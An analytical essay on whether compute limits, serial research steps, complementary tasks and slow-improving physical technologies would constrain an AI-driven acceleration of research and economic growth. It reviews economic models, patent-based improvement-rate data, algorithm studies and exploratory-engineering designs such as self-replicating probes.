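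The ceiling would also rise if AI helped expand the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu treat that sector as almost stationary compared with AI, because robots improve slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and still costs about $20,000. Their assumption is reasonable for the past thirty years, but it will only keep holding if AI doesn't make robots improve faster.

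### How much computing power holds back AI research

Kording and Marinescu take their value of ρ from studies of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used a figure from the same line of research to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this use of the formula.

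The question is whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any more chips. Researchers need computing power to run experiments that test new algorithms. Forethought gives research labour and computing power equal weight and holds computing power fixed. If ρ is negative, even unlimited AI research labour could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|).

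| ρ | Maximum speed-up with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 (Epoch AI's figure, from manufacturing) | About 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | About 100 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would let progress become at least 30 times as fast before computing power limited any further speedup. But changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises that limit from 32 times to more than 1,000 times, and studies of factories can hardly distinguish between two values that close.

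Forethought first questions the evidence behind the estimates of ρ. Economists measured it where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many factors of ten. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

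Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has suggested that this is because firms that suddenly have plenty of labour can't use it well at first, but in time invent methods that suit it. Forethought thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers might make this adjustment in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because finding out which new methods work may take experiments.

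A more convincing objection is that researchers need experiments rather than raw computing power, and a more efficient algorithm lets them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest AI models are informative. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so fewer experiments of that size are possible now than ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought says that it did not.

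Forethought also points out that there are several routes to better AI, such as designing cleverer experiments or extrapolating from small ones. The formula treats labour and computing power as links in one chain, but researchers need only one route that works. Forethought is less persuasive when it dismisses a limit below 10 as implausible, because it relies on asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, and their answers are guesses about the speed-up in dispute.

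Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that AI research could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. It thinks limited computing power probably wouldn't prevent an acceleration from starting but might well end it.

Direct evidence from AI research doesn't settle whether computing power limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how easily labour and computing power replace each other at leading AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so computing power need not be a bottleneck. When they allow for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two become strong complements, and extra researchers add almost nothing without more computing power. They had little data, especially on wages and on computing power used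 for research.

More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still calls the evidence mixed. It says it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but such experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

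Other inputs could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count human labour and data as inputs, along with the computing power for training and running AI systems. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if the number of tasks that only people can do falls too slowly while AI rapidly becomes more productive at everything else, those human tasks make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually limit how fast it can proceed.

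### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a model without this kind of ceiling and reach a much larger number. They ask what would happen if AI kept adding to the world's research effort after matching the human contribution.

In their model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power ¾, so doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Each doubling of the technology level also makes further progress about 5.3 times as hard (2 raised to the power 2.4). If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technology grows by ¾ × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

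MacAskill and Moorhouse then assume that the effective number of researchers, counting AI labour in human terms, grows fivefold each year for a decade, which they call conservative. By the end, technology is about 50 times its starting level, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the old rate. A century at the old rate would multiply it by only about 3.5, so their estimate could be far too high and the decade would still bring a century of progress.

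That margin covers errors in their estimate of AI's growth, but not a missing input. Their model has only one kind of research effort, which AI can supply without limit. Jones's model divides research into tasks. With θ at −1, it rules out a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up, unless AI takes over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers now perform. Jones applies this to Amodei's picture of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, no number of geniuses will bring a tenfold speed-up.

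Complete automation might not be enough either. If progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a fixed power, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this difficulty and suggest that AI researchers might take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving researchers added later with work that is harder to divide.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, centres his argument on the limits to parallel work. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round adds serial time.

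Better tools can reduce it, though. With an accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents among them. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that these tools allow people and machines to use at once.

The same limits apply to research on AI. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each training run contains calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Copies of one model can share code and results instantly, so replacing people with AI might bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But the copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken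 longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the tools for parallel work improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, they don't slow anything down, and the usual forecasts hold.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
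- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Forecasters usually use a simpler test for an explosion: how many times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles, a number they call r. If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate, because each round of progress would add more than enough research capacity to produce the next. Chan and colleagues report estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation.

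Trammell accepts that an r below 1 would rule out an explosion with fixed inputs. But he argues that an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion, because the past data come from a period when researchers were scarce and the tools for coordinating them seldom mattered. Nobody has measured how quickly those tools improve. Chan and colleagues likewise find no direct evidence on how much slow steps would limit AI research, although a training run can take three months or more.

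Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when additional agents stop helping. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion in technology, so his argument mostly casts doubt on forecasts of when that will happen.

### Combining fast fields with slow ones

Even a huge speed-up in one field may do little for the economy as a whole. Suppose there are ten equally important fields, and AI makes five of them ten times as productive but leaves the other five unchanged. The arithmetic mean of the speed-ups is 5.5, but the harmonic mean is 10 / (5/10 + 5/1), or about 1.8. The harmonic mean would reach only 2 even if the five fast fields became infinitely productive.

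The arithmetic mean is right if people can replace the products of one field with those of another, and the harmonic mean is closer if they need the products of all ten fields. Jones thinks they mostly need them all, and calls the result a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. His example is health, where a cure for heart disease helps less if the patient then develops cancer or dementia, so a much longer life requires progress against many diseases.

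The drag also grows over time. Suppose five fields improve by 10% a year and five by 1%. In the harmonic case, the total grows by 5.5% a year at first. As the products of the fast fields become plentiful, adding more matters less, so growth falls below 2.5% after twenty years and to about 1.1% after fifty.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this could mean for GDP. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and they measure the bottleneck with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is another way of writing ρ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and a value below 1 means that tasks need one another. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, GDP is multiplied by

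(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP. This would raise GDP by only 18% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, which matches Amdahl's law, and by about 240% if it is 0.75. These calculations hold everything else fixed, so they leave out any new technologies that the AI might invent.

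Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports the idea that machines add more to productivity by taking on new tasks than by improving at old ones. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call heroic, so the exact percentage deserves little trust. But the estimate agrees with Benjamin Jones's result that a wider range of tasks matters more than better performance on a few.

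Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, this time letting automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their March 2026 draft projects growth of nearly 10% by 2040, and incomes explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Charles Jones (2026) raised the 2040 figure to 13% in a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In these simulations, weak links mostly delay the large gains rather than prevent them. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, draws a similar lesson from Jones's published essay, which has the same title as his talk. Jones also says in the essay that AI will probably be the most transformative technology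 of the modern era.

Critics think the slow scenario leaves out too much. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that new ideas in the model improve tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Its author expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, although he accepts that shortages of energy and other resources would remain.

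Coey is right that people would aim research at the bottlenecks. But employers have long had good reasons to automate nursing and electrical work, and so far these haven't been enough. The blog's forecast depends almost entirely on robots arriving within a few years. If they don't, human labour remains the weak link by the blog's own account.

Another reply is that people can shift their spending towards the fast fields. Whether this helps depends on what the fields produce, as the example of ten fields shows.

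| | Spending stays where it is | Spending moves to where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| One field's products can replace another's | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| People need the products of every field (harmonic mean) | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

If the products can replace one another, all the money should go to the five fast fields, and the total rises tenfold. Kording and Marinescu find something similar when they treat physical goods and intelligence as substitutes, because more AI can then keep raising output even if physical production stands still. But if people need the products of every field, more of the money should go to the slow fields. Their share of spending rises from a half to about three quarters, and the gain increases only from 1.8 to 2.3.

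The history of computers suggests that the economy as a whole is closer to the second case. Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. People bought far more computing, but prices fell so quickly that they spent a smaller share of their income on it.

Substituting one approach for another is often easier within a single problem than across problems. In ageing research, for example, reliable biomarkers could replace long trials, because both can show whether a treatment works. But more software couldn't make up for a lack of drugs for ageing.

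## Records of how fast many technologies have improved

Technologies improve at very different rates, which makes it harder to believe that one answer about bottlenecks fits them all. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated how fast performance improves in 1,757 domains. Their estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and treat wrinkles to 228.8% a year for software that manages computer networks.

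| Domain | Patents | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 64,666 | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 233,828 | 42.6% |
| Electrical connectors | 51,517 | 17.0% |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 30,887 | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 118,270 | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 24,810 | 6.5% |
| Candles | 124 | 2.8% |

At these rates, performance doubles in about ten years for pharmaceuticals and 25 years for candles. Most domains improve at a rate closer to that of candles than to that of software. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% by less than 25%. Only 201 domains, about 11%, improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year. The twenty fastest-improving domains all depend on software.

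### How patents stand in for performance

Nobody has measured the performance of most technologies over decades, so Singh and colleagues estimated it from about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The US patent office used both an American and an international classification system, and the team defined a domain as any overlap of at least 100 patents between a class in one system and a class in the other. These domains cover 97% of the patents, so a wider survey could use them as its sampling frame.

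The estimate comes from patent citations. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and a patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and citing habits differ between fields, so Singh and colleagues compared how central each patent was in the real network with how central it was in 1,000 networks with randomly shuffled citations. The shuffling kept the number and age of each patent's citations the same. The researchers then ranked the patents from 0 to 1.

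Thirty technologies have good measurements of performance. In earlier work on those thirty, a very similar measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to the same technologies and used it to estimate the rest. Apart from a statistical correction, the yearly rate K depends on a domain's average centrality X like this:

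K = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

A domain with an average centrality of 0.5 would improve by about 16% a year, and one with 0.6 by about 29%. Small errors in centrality therefore cause large errors in the estimated rate, especially for the fastest domains. Direct checks are also scarcest for those domains, because hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over long periods. The figure of 228.8% is therefore much less reliable than the general finding that most domains improve slowly and a few improve very fast.

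The percentages also measure different things. Doubling the performance of a candle and doubling the performance of a memory chip are not equally useful, so we can't use the percentages to rank the domains by how much good their progress did.

### Cost curves and their two explanations

Direct records usually track cost, and researchers fit them with one of two laws. Moore's law began as a claim about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

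cost = c₀ e^(−kt)

Wright's law ties cost to experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes and found that it fell as manufacturers built more of them. If x is the total number of units ever made, then

cost = c₀ x^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. Basnet and Magee (2016) point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that Wright looked only at better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied his law much more widely.

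Researchers test such a law by hindcasting. They fit the law to the data up to some past date, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecast with what happened. Then they repeat the test with other dates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used this method on 53 technologies.

They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, which means that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of s, a forecaster who estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead makes an error with a variance of

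s² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, the typical error is √30, or about 5.5, times the size of a typical yearly shock. Knowing the trend perfectly would only reduce this to about 3.2 times.

The two laws forecast about equally well. *Technological Parasitism* quotes a comparison by Nagy and colleagues (2013) in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage, and finds that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

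This is because, if total production grows by a steady 20% a year, Wright's law with w at 0.32 predicts that cost will fall by about 6% every year, and Moore's law also predicts a steady percentage fall. Their predictions differ noticeably only when production speeds up or slows down sharply.

The hindcasts give good evidence that technologies improve at their own long-run rates, and that the differences between those rates are more than noise. They give much weaker evidence about what causes the rates. Moore's law would suggest that progress comes with time, whatever anyone does, and Wright's law that people can speed it up by making more. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military production in the Second World War, in which experience and the passage of time each explained about half the fall in cost. But "experience" there could include better tools, larger factories and practised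 workers as well as better thinking.

Published cost curves also over-represent successful technologies. A cost curve requires decades of price data, which people keep mainly for products that continue to sell. Technologies that never worked, or that cost too much to reach the market, have no curve. Researchers also have more reason to study solar cells than a product whose price has barely changed. Singh and colleagues calculate that the technologies with reliable measurements account for less than 15% of American patents.

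Their own survey partly shares this problem. It covers many more technologies, but they fitted its formula to thirty that somebody had thought worth measuring. They are reassured that their spread of rates resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found, but this is a weaker check than it seems because both are based on technologies with long records.

### Half of all algorithm families have barely improved

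Software dominates the fast end of the patent survey, which suggests that progress may be slow on problems that need a laboratory and fast on those that don't. Algorithms are a good test because improving one takes almost nothing except thought. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it reduced the number of steps needed in the worst case as the problem grows.

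Just under half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The rest fell in between, and how much they improved depended on the size of the problem. Replacing an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, and about 33 million when n is a billion.

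| Size of the problem | Improvement per year in the median family | Families that improved faster than computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Nobody working on these problems had to wait for cells to grow or for a regulator to approve a trial, so something else must explain the slow half. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families have received little attention, some already have the best possible algorithm, and some remain intractable. Sorting a list by comparing its items is an example of the second kind. Mathematicians have proved that no such method can beat roughly n log n steps in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, already achieves that. More intelligence could not beat that limit, but it might help a great deal with a problem that nobody has seriously tried to solve.

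Algorithms also tend to improve in rare, large jumps. One family of algorithms arranges items in a tree so that a computer can find the most popular ones quickly. The obvious method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of items, n. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n, which is still the best. The family's record up to 1970 showed no progress and no sign that any was coming.

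Sherry and Thompson's measure counts only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it leaves out the nearly perfect tours that people have found for very large travelling salesman problems. People may therefore have made good progress on some of the families with flat records by using approximate methods.

### Designs whose parts depend on one another

One explanation for the differences, from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) by McNerney and colleagues, is that the rate of improvement depends on how many parts of a design an engineer has to change at once. This explanation applies to both machines and software.

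Suppose each part costs between 0 and 1, and the cost of a new version is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If a part now costs 0.1, one attempt in ten will produce a cheaper one. But if changing it means changing two other parts that also cost 0.1, only one attempt in a thousand will make all three cheaper.

More generally, if d parts have to change together and each costs c, the chance of success is roughly c^d. A successful attempt saves an amount proportional to c. The cost therefore falls, per attempt, at a rate proportional to c^(d+1), and after t attempts it is proportional to

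t^(−1/d)

McNerney and colleagues reach a more general result in which the exponent is 1/(d\*γ), where d\* measures how strongly the parts of the design depend on one another and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. When γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if each part is independent, eight times as many if three parts must change together, and 1,024 times as many if ten must.

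This would explain why software improves so quickly. Programmers divide their work into modules so that they can change one without disturbing the others, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is one of the few paths to very fast improvement. But they didn't measure how the parts of their 1,757 technologies depend on one another, so although the theory fits the pattern they found, they didn't test it.

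In this model, the effect of intelligence depends on how people use it. If AI only makes more random attempts, a complicated design still improves slowly. When ten parts must change together, a thousand times as many attempts only halves the cost. But a good engineer doesn't choose at random. McNerney and colleagues point out that people could also speed up a technology's long-run improvement by redesigning it so that fewer parts depend on one another. Such a redesign mostly takes thought, and in the model it changes the exponent.

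### Industries held back by their suppliers

A technology can also improve slowly because of an input its makers have to buy. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, give the example of cars. Better engine software and safety sensors can't produce a good electric car without a good battery. The first Toyota Prius, in 1997, relied mainly on its petrol engine because its nickel battery could only assist. Lithium-ion batteries later made fully electric cars possible, along with drones and other products that few people had foreseen.

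To see whether this happens widely, Acemoglu and colleagues studied 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour, machinery, energy and materials. For each industry, they calculated the average productivity growth of its suppliers and how much that growth varied between them. An average of 3%, for example, could mean that every supplier improved by 3%, or that half improved by 6% and half did not improve at all.

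Productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers improved at uneven rates. Doubling the variance among suppliers was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the average industry grew by 1.8 points in five years. In a rough calculation, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the ten fastest industries had grown a fifth more slowly and the slower half had sped up enough to keep the suppliers' average the same. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole would have grown 0.6 points faster.

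Their leading bottlenecks include pharmaceutical preparations, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors. The last is surprising because electrical connectors improve faster than most domains in the patent survey. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is loose. But an input can hold others back even if it isn't slow by ordinary standards. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about batteries, which became a bottleneck because everything around them had improved.

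The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because something else, such as a shock to a group of related industries, could affect suppliers and customers together. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using technological progress outside the United States to predict how unevenly suppliers would advance, and got similar results. They also found the same pattern in patents, where fields that draw on unevenly advancing ideas produce fewer patents.

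They also argue that growing unevenness can account for essentially all of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity over their period, which is harder to accept. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, a published response, argues that their account does not address the well-known slowdown after the early 1970s, the revival in the mid-1990s and the second slowdown in the mid-2000s. It attributes this omission to the productivity data they used. The link between uneven suppliers and slow industries could still hold even if this criticism undermines their explanation of the national slowdown.

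### Bottlenecks everywhere, but very different gains

Jones takes his figure for θ, which describes how much a weak task holds back the strong ones, from a study of this kind. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields of science and technology and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

Ahmadpoor and Jones tested which kind of average of team members' individual citation rates best predicted the team's success. If one author's papers usually receive 90 citations and another's receive 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, but the harmonic mean, which corresponds to a θ of −1, is only 18. Joint papers tended to do about as well as the harmonic mean predicts. This seems to support the view that progress is bottlenecked everywhere, but the estimates come from teams of people rather than technologies.

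In the study, a weaker colleague pulled a team down more than a stronger one lifted it. Jones argues that the same principle applies when machines do some of the tasks. That may be right, but a weak co-author differs from a slow clinical trial, and the study didn't measure what happens when one task becomes a thousand times faster.

Even if θ were −1 in every field, Jones's formula would still give very different gains, depending on how much of the work AI can do. The table shows the gains if AI becomes 100 times as productive at some share of the work.

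| Share of research spending on tasks that AI improves | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 28 times |
| 99% | 84 times |

Every row has a bottleneck of the same strength, yet the speed-ups range from hardly noticeable to enormous. Gains can therefore differ greatly between fields even if every field has complementary inputs, so knowing that a field has such inputs is little help in predicting whether progress on a particular problem will be fast.

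### What a slow record can mean

A technology that has improved slowly isn't necessarily bottlenecked. Progress can be slow because few people have worked on the technology, because it has little room left to improve, or because it lacks some input that effort can't replace. That missing input may be good reasoning, in which case a slow record is a reason to expect more from AI.

| Why progress has been slow | Possible example | What more intelligence might add |
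|---|---|---|
| Few people have tried | Candles, with only 124 patents | Unknown, possibly a lot |
| Little headroom is left | Sorting by comparison | Almost nothing |
| Trials or measurements take a long time | A drug for ageing | Little, unless it finds a way around them |
| Good reasoning is scarce | The Jacobian Conjecture | A great deal |

The Jacobian Conjecture's record was flat until, by Smith's account, an AI model disproved it.

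Correcting for effort is hard. Singh and colleagues used the number of patents in a domain as a rough measure of effort and found that it explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. They conclude that ideas from other fields matter far more than work within a domain. But their measure of centrality already adjusts for the size of a patent's class, which may have removed some of the effect they were looking for. Patents are also an uneven measure of effort, since some industries patent nearly everything and others rely on secrecy.

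In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in several fields, including computer chips, farming and medicine, by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers behind it. Research productivity fell sharply over time in almost all of them. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips at the steady pace known as Moore's law, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Without the additional researchers, chips would presumably have improved more slowly.

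This could mean that ideas get harder to find, or that adding people helps less and less because they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. An AI more capable than today's researchers might be what a field needs if the remaining ideas are difficult, but it would still have to wait for equipment. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers, adjusted for what they cost to employ, so they couldn't observe what much better researchers would have done.

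These studies compared industries, teams, or the same technology at different dates. None varied intelligence while holding everything else fixed, and humans did all the reasoning. The patent survey ends in 2015 and the supplier study in 2007, well before AI could do much of the work.

The records can still narrow down the possibilities. Pharmaceuticals are the second-largest domain in the survey, with 118,270 patents, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their improvement rate of 7.1% a year. Drugs also have plenty of room to improve, since many diseases still have no cure. That leaves a bottleneck as the likeliest explanation, but the record can't show whether drug developers mainly lack an understanding of biology or faster trials. Better reasoning might supply that understanding, but it might not speed up trials.

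## Studies of single technologies

To find out whether a technology is improving slowly for lack of good ideas or for some other reason, we have to look closely at how it is made. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4: cheap power* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder compares the energy industry uses to make each of 123 materials with the thermodynamic minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, so even a perfect process could only halve their energy use. Copper producers have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of metal, which takes far more energy than the chemistry. Titanium producers still use a wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed. An average over these metals would show room for improvement, but not that each faces a different obstacle.

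### Epoch AI's three steps

Epoch AI wants researchers to study future technologies this closely. In the July 2026 essay that includes the rocketry example, it proposes three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. A study might assume AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip.
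3. Work out how many years the project would take with that AI, or the resources it would use.

Researchers would then vary the second step, for example by making the AI workers think a hundred times faster. If that barely shortens the estimate, thinking speed isn't the bottleneck. We can't answer this question with forecasts of economic growth. Even if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we still wouldn't know whether people could travel to other stars.

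Epoch AI argues that studying whether a superintelligence could build a technology doesn't require predicting what it would do, which nobody can. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, smarter ones still might, and the failed design would at least show which extra abilities they would need.

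### Designing what nobody can build yet

The proposal builds on an older practice called exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, a design in this practice leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could make, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, describes the aim as finding lower bounds on future capabilities, in a passage that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes. Carnot's limit sets the maximum efficiency of any heat engine, whereas an exploratory design shows that some device can reach at least a certain level of performance, and perhaps do much better.

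The method only works where the science is settled. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and long-range weather forecasts because they would need new science rather than better engineering. He wants simple designs with generous safety margins, based on thoroughly tested physical laws. He also insists that such a design only shows what is possible and does not predict what will happen.

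Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation is the standard example. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and the rocket has mass m₀ with its fuel and m₁ without it, the speed it gains is

v ln(m₀ / m₁)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much full as empty. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 km/s, the ratio is only 8.5. A book review on the website Fourmilab points out that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems. He could still conclude that liquid hydrogen and oxygen were better than gunpowder, because the difference between the two ratios is too large for any detail of the engine to reverse.

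Engineers didn't follow his route exactly. The German V-2, which reached space in 1944, burned alcohol instead of hydrogen, and no hydrogen-fuelled rocket flew successfully until 1963. Japan later put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuels, which by then were far better than gunpowder. His calculation was right about what hydrogen could do, but it ruled out only gunpowder, not all solid fuels.

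In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke used equally well-known physics to propose communication satellites. Higher orbits take longer, and at a height of about 36,000 km an orbit takes exactly one day, so a satellite there above the equator stays over the same spot. Clarke saw that three such satellites could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before anyone did this reliably. Like Tsiolkovsky, he correctly identified what physics allowed but not the machine that would do it. He pictured crewed space stations, but transistors later made small automatic satellites possible.

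### Probes to every reachable galaxy

More ambitious designs depend on longer chains of assumptions. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

Armstrong and Sandberg simulate a plan to take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A tenth of their power lifts material into space, half of that material is usable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. The new collectors then power the next round. On these figures, the first square kilometre would produce nearly 700 more in five years, so six rounds would surround the sun. In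 their simulation, the job takes 31 years. Even if each round produced only a tenth as much, it would take about nine rounds, or 45 years. Most of the details have little effect on the total time, but it depends completely on factories that can build more factories without human help.

The launch time depends much more on one guess, the weight of the machine that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. If the launches used all the swarm's power, they would then take between 24 minutes and six hours, depending on how the probes slow down at their destination. With a 500-tonne machine, from a detailed design published in 1980, they would take between 754 and 11,400 years.

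The rocket equation also makes the braking engines a weak point. A nuclear fission rocket that slows 30 grams from half the speed of light would weigh about 31 tonnes at launch. If its exhaust were 10% slower, it would weigh more than four times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission assumption is probably their least conservative.

The 31 years begin when the automated mine on Mercury starts work. Armstrong and Sandberg treat the necessary AI and self-copying machines as plausible "over the next few millennia", which is soon enough for their argument about why we see no aliens but doesn't show what AI could build by 2040. Epoch AI nonetheless summarises the paper as showing that humanity could launch such a project within decades.

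### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Binder's solar study is the only public example Epoch AI could find of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. He assumes that robots and computers have replaced human labour, and asks how fast an energy system could then expand. The key quantity is the energy payback time, T, the number of days a power system takes to produce the energy used to make it. If all its output goes into building more of the same, the system can grow by at most a fraction 1/T per day, so it takes at least 0.69T days to double.

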